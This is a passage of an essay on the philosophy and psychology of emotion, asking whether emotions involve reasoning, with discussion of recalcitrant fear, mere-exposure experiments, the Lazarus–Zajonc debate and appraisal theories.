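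Perceptualists avoid the contradiction by comparing emotion to perception. A pencil standing in a glass of water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and she isn't contradicting herself. But there is nothing wrong with her either, and nobody would tell her to stop seeing the pencil that way. There does seem to be something wrong with the woman at the bridge, who should apparently either stop being afraid or reconsider whether the bridge is safe. Perceptualists therefore seem to have the opposite problem from judgmentalists, because they miss a real conflict.

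Beliefs can also survive their refutation. Suppose a man hears that the police have arrested his neighbour for theft, and then that they went to the wrong house. He admits he no longer has any evidence against his neighbour, but he still believes the neighbour is a thief. His belief conflicts with his judgement about the evidence. As the eliminativist points out, he can't conclude that his neighbour is innocent without believing it. The woman's fear conflicts with something more basic, her conclusion that the bridge itself is safe. Her fear is easier to criticise than the look of the pencil, but she has less control over it than people usually have over their beliefs.

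Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, argues that an emotion can conflict with a judgment without being stubborn. Suppose you turn a corner, see a large, brightly coloured snake and are afraid. You then recognise the markings of a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, and you calm down. Your fear wasn't recalcitrant, because it didn't persist, but for a moment you feared something you judged harmless, and that moment needs explaining just as much. You need not have felt any conflict, since people can be inconsistent without noticing it. Grzankowski concludes that many theories of emotion could explain the conflict, so recalcitrant emotions matter less for choosing between theories than philosophers have assumed.

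Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, also doubts that recalcitrant emotions can be used to choose a theory, but for different reasons. He thinks philosophers have confused emotions that have no evaluative judgement behind them with emotions that conflict with a judgement. A sudden fear can arise before you have judged anything, so there is no judgement behind it and none for it to conflict with. A fear of your neighbour's dog could rest on an unconscious judgement that the dog is dangerous while you consciously judge that it is harmless. Those judgements would really contradict each other, as judgmentalists think happens in every recalcitrant emotion.

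Majeed's second reason is that an emotion can break several different norms. He takes two from Döring and three from Ronald de Sousa. They give different verdicts on the woman at the bridge:

| Norm | Does her fear break it? |
|---|---|
| Don't judge both that something is so and that it isn't | Only if fear is a judgement |
| If you believe you ought to do something, intend to do it | Yes, if she believes she ought to cross and fear stops her from intending to |
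| An emotion should represent the world correctly | Yes, if the bridge is safe |
| An emotion should fulfil its function, such as drawing attention to what matters | Yes, if it fixes her attention on a harmless bridge |
| An emotion should fit the typical situations in which people learn it | Perhaps not, because a long drop is a typical reason for fear |

The verdict can also depend on whose point of view we take. A man on safari wrongly judges that a lion is tame but is afraid of it anyway. His fear is serving its purpose, although he may well think he is being irrational. Döring denies that recalcitrant emotions make people irrational. Majeed doesn't go that far, but he thinks that until philosophers agree on which norms apply to emotions, a vague sense that the woman is irrational can't show which theory of emotion is right.

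This is a good reason not to reject perceptualism just because the woman seems more irrational than someone looking at a pencil. It helps judgmentalism less, and Majeed himself thinks that recalcitrant emotions count against that view. Few people would accept that everyone with a fear of heights is making contradictory judgements, so the objection to judgmentalism doesn't depend on a subtle comparison of norms.

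### No inference, encapsulated inference or bad inference

The woman's fear has three possible explanations. It may not come from an inference at all. It may come from an encapsulated inference, which can't use what she knows about the engineers' tests. Or it may come from an inference that can use this knowledge but does so badly.

Her fear isn't the conclusion of her reasoning about the tests, because that reasoning led her to conclude that the bridge was safe. A different inference could still have produced it, perhaps from the depth of the canyon and the lack of anything solid beneath her. The fear's persistence doesn't rule this out. If perception involves unconscious inference, as Helmholtz thought, then the pencil looks bent because of an inference that knowledge doesn't correct.

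Some cases do involve bad inference. The woman might take the tests seriously but give too much weight to the tiny chance that the engineers missed a crack. More thorough tests should then reassure her a little. If no test makes any difference, it is misleading to say that she is weighing the evidence badly, because her fear comes from a process that doesn't involve weighing it. Siegel similarly distinguishes responding badly to evidence from failing to respond to it.

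So if the most stubborn fears involve inference at all, it is better described as encapsulated than as bad. But not all emotions are encapsulated. Your fear of the snake faded as soon as you recognised its markings, and Helena's anger drew on many things she knew about her department.

Recalcitrance can't show whether the woman's fear comes from an inference, because a fear that came from an association or a built-in response would also persist despite the engineers' assurances. A better test would be to change something she can see, such as by hanging a strong net under the glass. If her fear comes from an association between heights and falling, it should fade only after many safe crossings. If it comes from an inference about what would happen to her if the glass broke, it should drop the first time she sees the net. The net might also calm her just by hiding the drop, so researchers would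 need to compare it with a similar net that hangs loose on one side and wouldn't catch anyone. If only the secure net calmed her, that would be good evidence of an inference that could use what she saw but not what she had read.

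## How much processing different emotions involve

Hanging a net under the glass bridge might show whether one woman's fear comes from an inference, but the result wouldn't apply to every emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the fear of a suddenly looming object with the fear of losing a chess match, which takes much more sophisticated processing. Someone who calls emotion "higher-level reasoning" probably has cases like the chess match in mind, though "higher-level" can mean several things.

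### Four meanings of "higher-level"

Suppose a chess player becomes afraid that she will lose. Her fear, or the thinking behind it, could be higher-level in at least four ways:

- It could be conscious and deliberate. She works through the next few moves and finds that she can't save her queen.
- It could be abstract and based on an internal model. She fears a defeat that is still twenty moves away, which she can foresee only because she knows how such games tend to go.
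- It could be cortical, which means that it takes place in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.
- It could be about her own mental states. She notices that she is starting to panic, or doubts that she has calculated correctly.

Processing can be abstract, deliberate, cortical or a response to one's own state of mind, but these features don't always go together. An experienced player may see at a glance that she is losing, which is abstract but not deliberate. Hearing a click involves the auditory cortex but no deliberation. Someone who feels unsure whether a pattern is dense or sparse is responding to her own state of mind, but she needn't be thinking abstractly.

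The evidence that emotion and reasoning share brain regions is about where activity occurs, so it could directly support only the claim that emotion involves the cortex. Many of the shared regions, including the vmPFC and the anterior midcingulate cortex, are in the cortex. But so are regions for seeing and hearing, so this does little to show that emotion is reasoning. Showing that an emotion was deliberate, abstract or about the person's own mind would require reverse inference, which is inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region.

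Some emotional processing may not need the cortex. *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (Lazarus, 1991) discusses the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of how sensory signals reach the amygdala. Signals about complex stimuli go through the cortex, while signals about simple ones can come directly from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The direct route allows a fast, crude judgement of danger, which more detailed processing can later correct.

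### Liking a shape without recognising it

In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or dislike something before they know what it is. He pointed out that a rabbit can't study a snake's markings before deciding to run. He limited his claim to preferences, such as liking Brie more than Camembert, and explicitly excluded anger, guilt and shame.

Zajonc's main evidence was the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), he had reported that students' ranking of ten American cities as places to live correlated at 0.85 with how often the cities' names appeared in print. That could be because people write more about places they like, so experiments were needed to test whether exposure causes liking. According to *The mere exposure effect depends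 on an odor's initial pleasantness*, researchers have since replicated the effect in hundreds of experiments, mostly with neutral images.

One explanation is that people enjoy recognising things. To test this, W. R. Wilson had volunteers listen to a story in one ear and check it against a printed text while random melodies, each played five times, came through the other ear. In two experiments, the volunteers later recognised the melodies 59% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They still preferred the melodies they had heard to new ones, with average ratings of 4.12 against 3.30 in the first experiment and 3.66 against 3.03 in the second.

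Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, used a stricter test with 24 people and 20 irregular black octagons. Half of the people saw one set of ten octagons and half saw the other, so differences in the shapes' attractiveness could not explain the result. Each octagon appeared five times, for a thousandth of a second in dim light. People then saw ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, each pair for one second. They said which octagon they liked better and which they had seen before.

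Participants picked the old octagon as familiar 48% of the time, about what guessing would give, but they liked it better 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old octagons overall, while only five recognised them at better than chance. The effect is modest, since chance would give 50%.

Later work casts doubt on whether people can acquire a preference for something without any awareness of seeing it. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) showed images to one eye, hid them by flashing patterns to the other, and checked on every trial whether the volunteers had noticed anything. Exposure increased liking only when people were aware of the images. The people in the 1980 experiment may have glimpsed some of the octagons without remembering them.

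Even if Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc were right about awareness, their experiment would not establish the claim in the subtitle of Zajonc's paper, that preferences need no inferences. The volunteers in Reverberi's experiment seem to have made an inference from something they never consciously saw. Zajonc accepts that his own volunteers must have told the octagons apart in some way.

A popular explanation of the mere exposure effect is that repeated exposure makes a shape easier to process and people mistake this ease for liking. Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues (2014), in *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, found some support for it. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and people's pupils were smaller on average during exposure when the effect occurred than when it didn't. But ease might also feel good in itself, without people having to interpret it.

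### What Zajonc and Lazarus meant by cognition

Lazarus, in contrast to Zajonc, held that appraisal is necessary and sufficient for emotion. He distinguished appraisal from knowledge, which a person can have without feeling any emotion. Two people may know that a factory is closing, but only the one who works there has to appraise what this means for her.

Lazarus thought that even young babies appraise events. When an experimenter holds their arms still, three-month-olds show only general distress. Four-month-olds look angry and stare at the experimenter's hand, and seven-month-olds look at the experimenter's face. He took this as a sign that babies soon understand that someone is thwarting them.

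Kappas (2006) reports in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…* that commentators agree the dispute between Lazarus and Zajonc was largely about the words "emotion" and "cognition". Lazarus counted fast, automatic evaluation as cognition. Zajonc usually meant something more elaborate, such as recognising an object or weighing up its features. They also disagreed about what an emotion is. In *On the primacy of cognition* (1984), Lazarus questioned whether sensory preferences are emotions. If they aren't, a liking for octagons can't be a counterexample to his view.

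LeDoux tried to settle the disagreement between Lazarus and Zajonc by asking what the brain does with a stimulus. Scherer (1993) reports in *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology* that LeDoux thought Lazarus might be right that the brain always has to transform the incoming signal in some way to work out its significance. But LeDoux agreed with Zajonc that this processing need not be high-level or conscious, or take place in the cortex.

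Part of the disagreement was about what happens in the brain, rather than about words. Cocaine makes people euphoric, and Lazarus suggested that it may do so by making them feel powerful and secure, which they then appraise as good. The alternative is that the drug changes mood directly. Lazarus admitted that these claims would be hard to test.

Neither answer would show that emotion is reasoning. LeDoux was willing to call the evaluation of a stimulus cognitive because it is a computation, but computation alone isn't reasoning, since a pocket calculator also computes. Even if Lazarus is right that every emotion requires appraisal, someone still has to show that appraisal is an inference and that the whole person makes it.

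### Three levels of appraisal

Magda Arnold had already described two kinds of appraisal in 1960. In an example that Kappas quotes, someone stabs a finger towards your eye and you flinch, even though you know he doesn't mean to touch you. Arnold called the appraisal behind the flinch intuitive. The second kind, reflective appraisal, comes later and can correct it. Kappas argues that Zajonc's findings are consistent with this view, because intuitive appraisal doesn't require people to recognise what they are appraising.

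Leventhal and Scherer (1987), in *The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*, proposed three levels instead of two. Here is how they would apply to a woman whose phone rings at three in the morning:

1. At the sensory-motor level, built-in responses react to simple features. The sudden noise makes her jump.
2. At the schematic level, memories of similar experiences produce a response. Her father died during the night and the hospital phoned, so she is filled with dread before she has picked up the phone.
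3. At the conceptual level, she uses general knowledge and can think things through. She sees her son's name on the screen, remembers that he has just landed in Australia, and concludes that he has forgotten the time difference. The dread turns into irritation.

In Leventhal and Scherer's model, a continuous series of checks activates these levels. The checks concern whether something is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps or hinders the person's goals, whether she can cope with it, and whether it fits social norms and her own values. The call immediately strikes her as new and unpleasant, but she has to work out why her son is calling before she can judge whether he has been inconsiderate.

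The case for reasoning is strongest for the irritation and weakest for the jump, which needs only a loud noise. The dread is harder to classify. Lazarus says schematic processing develops when someone appraises something the same way so often that the knowledge and the appraisal seem to fuse. The woman may once have reasoned that calls at night bring bad news, and now respond without repeating the reasoning. She would then be like the clerk with the printed price chart, who gives an answer that somebody worked out earlier. But she could also have acquired the dread from one terrible night, without any reasoning.

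Lazarus warns that automatic processing isn't always primitive. It can also be abstract and symbolic, as in the experienced chess player's fear. An emotion can also follow a lot of reasoning without itself being reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein in which a built-in mechanism compares new beliefs with a person's existing beliefs and desires. For example, a voter who expects her candidate to lose might spend election night working out from partial results that the candidate has won. She feels the conflict with her expectation as surprise and the fulfilment of her desire as pleasure. On this theory, she works out the result by reasoning, but the pleasure then arises without further reasoning.

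### Awareness of one's own fear

LeDoux later made higher-level processing central to the experience of emotion. Scherer quotes LeDoux's 1989 speculation that a feeling might result when the brain combines its representations of a stimulus and its significance with a representation of the self. LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown developed this into a theory in *A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* (2017). They argue that circuits involving the amygdala can detect a threat and trigger freezing or a faster heartbeat without any conscious fear. In their view, a person feels afraid only when networks in the cortex represent what is happening and that it is happening to her.

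If the theory is right, the experience of fear is higher-level in two senses, since it is cortical and it involves representing one's own state. The main objection is that the theory seems to require too developed a sense of self. Babies and many animals may have only a rudimentary one, but they certainly look as though they feel fear.

LeDoux and Brown can reply that the behaviour is misleading, because the circuits involved can produce it without any feeling. Scherer notes that some patients with brain damage burst into tears or laughter without feeling anything that matches. These cases show that expression and feeling can separate after an injury, but they are much weaker evidence that the two are separate in a healthy baby who screams when a stranger picks her up.

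Even if LeDoux and Brown's theory is correct, fear need not be the result of inference. The theory requires a frightened person to represent her own state, but not to infer it from anything else. A man can be aware that his foot itches, for example, without having inferred it.

### Changing an emotion by thinking again

Cognitive reappraisal means changing an emotion by thinking differently about what caused it. Lazarus describes an early laboratory experiment on this that Folkins published in 1970. Volunteers saw a sign showing when they would get an electric shock. Some groups waited 30 seconds or a minute, and others waited several minutes or longer. Folkins recorded how distressed they felt and how their bodies reacted.

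People were most stressed during the shortest wait, and less stressed when they waited three or five minutes. In interviews afterwards, volunteers who had these longer waits described telling themselves, for instance, that an academic researcher wouldn't dare injure them. Folkins also interrupted other volunteers at various points during the wait, to check that people weren't misremembering their thoughts.

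A longer wait also gives the body time to calm down, so the difference in stress might not be due to reappraisal. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making all participants wait five minutes and giving only half of them a good reason to expect a mild shock. If that half calmed down more, it would suggest that reappraisal helped lower their stress.

If reappraisal does explain the result, the volunteers reasoned that they were fairly safe because a university was running the experiment and universities don't let researchers injure people. They did this reasoning when they were already afraid, and it made them less afraid, so it seems to be part of regulating the fear. Arnold's account fits this well. In a passage that Kappas quotes, she wrote that reflection corrects the intuitive estimate and that the emotion then changes with the new estimate, so on her view the reasoning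 affects the emotion only indirectly.

Lazarus might object that this puts the appraisal outside the emotion. He thinks the appraisal causes the emotion and remains part of it, just as a microbe causes a disease and has to stay in the body for the patient to remain ill. If so, the volunteers reached a new appraisal by reasoning, and their milder fear contained it. But reasoning could change fear without being part of it, as an antibiotic changes a disease by killing the microbe. At most, Lazarus's view makes the conclusion of the reasoning part of the emotion, and the reasoning itself would still have come before.

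Reappraisal also has limits. Zajonc cites a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard in which people learned that the researchers had invented their success or failure at a task. Their feelings about it often persisted anyway.

### Five emotional episodes compared

The fifth episode in the table below is new. A man persuaded a friend to turn down a job abroad. A year later, he asks himself why. He remembers that he never looked into the job and that he had been dreading her departure. He concludes that he was thinking of himself, and he feels guilty. This matches Lazarus's description of guilt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises as appraising an event as relevant to one's goals, contrary to them, a moral transgression and one's own fault.

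The table shows whether each episode meets three criteria: the taking condition, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's built-in rules of logic, and rational evaluability, which means that the emotion can be more or less reasonable depending on what it came from. The last column covers two behavioural markers, which are responding sensibly to a new combination of facts and changing the response when the reasons for it no longer hold.

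| Episode | Taking condition | Rule-guided transition | Rational evaluability | Behavioural markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle at a noise | No | No | No | No |
| Liking a repeated shape | No | No | Disputed | No |
| A rat's inferred fear | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Anger at an unfair promotion | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Partly |
| Guilt reached by reflection | Judgement: yes. Guilt: disputed | Judgement: yes. Guilt: only if it changes too |

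Startle fails every test for reasoning. A loud bang makes people jump even when they know it is harmless, and nobody thinks they jumped for a bad reason. Some psychologists call startle a reflex and don't count it as an emotion.

Whether liking an octagon can be judged rational or irrational depends on the standard and on what causes the liking. Zajonc thinks people are never wrong about what they like, and nothing about an octagon seems to make liking it reasonable or unreasonable. But if people mistake ease of processing for liking, someone could point out their error. By Laukaityte and Colombo's ecological standard, it may also be sensible to like things that keep turning up and do no harm.

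All four criteria are in dispute for the rat that fears a sound it has never heard with a shock:

- The rat could meet the taking condition only in Melis's unreflective sense, and freezing doesn't show whether it has the feeling that this requires.
- It could be following a rule only if it connects its memories at the test, and even then it may just be associating.
- Laukaityte and Colombo could assess the fear by how well it serves the rat, but Siegel's standard applies to beliefs, and it is unclear whether a rat has beliefs of the right kind.
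- It seems to show both behavioural markers, but a direct association between the sound and the shock could explain them.

Helena's anger about Felix's promotion is a more promising candidate for reasoning. She may be unable to turn her evidence into an argument, in which case she meets the taking condition only if a tacit taking is enough. Her anger might come from a rule of logic or from an emotional disposition of the kind that Echeverri describes. Inferentialists and perceptualists disagree about whether her anger is rationally evaluable. She shows one of the behavioural markers, because her anger combined many separate observations. We don't know whether she shows the other, which would require her to calm down if she learned, for example, that Joan had withdrawn her application.

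The man's judgement that he acted selfishly passes every test, and his thinking is higher-level in all four senses, assuming it depends on his cortex. It is less clear whether his guilt passes. It meets Boghossian's condition only if feeling guilty is partly a way of accepting that he did wrong, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's only if it includes a sentence-like thought that he reached by logic. On Reisenzein's theory, a built-in mechanism would compare his new belief about himself with his desire to be a good friend, and he would feel the result. Perceptualists would also deny that the guilt is based on his reasons.

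Suppose he then finds an old email in which he listed serious problems with the employer, and realises that he had looked into the job after all. This should make him less sure that he acted selfishly. If his guilt also eases, it is responding to the same evidence as his judgement. If he still feels guilty weeks later, like the people who kept their feelings about an invented failure, his guilt looks more like an after-effect of the judgement.
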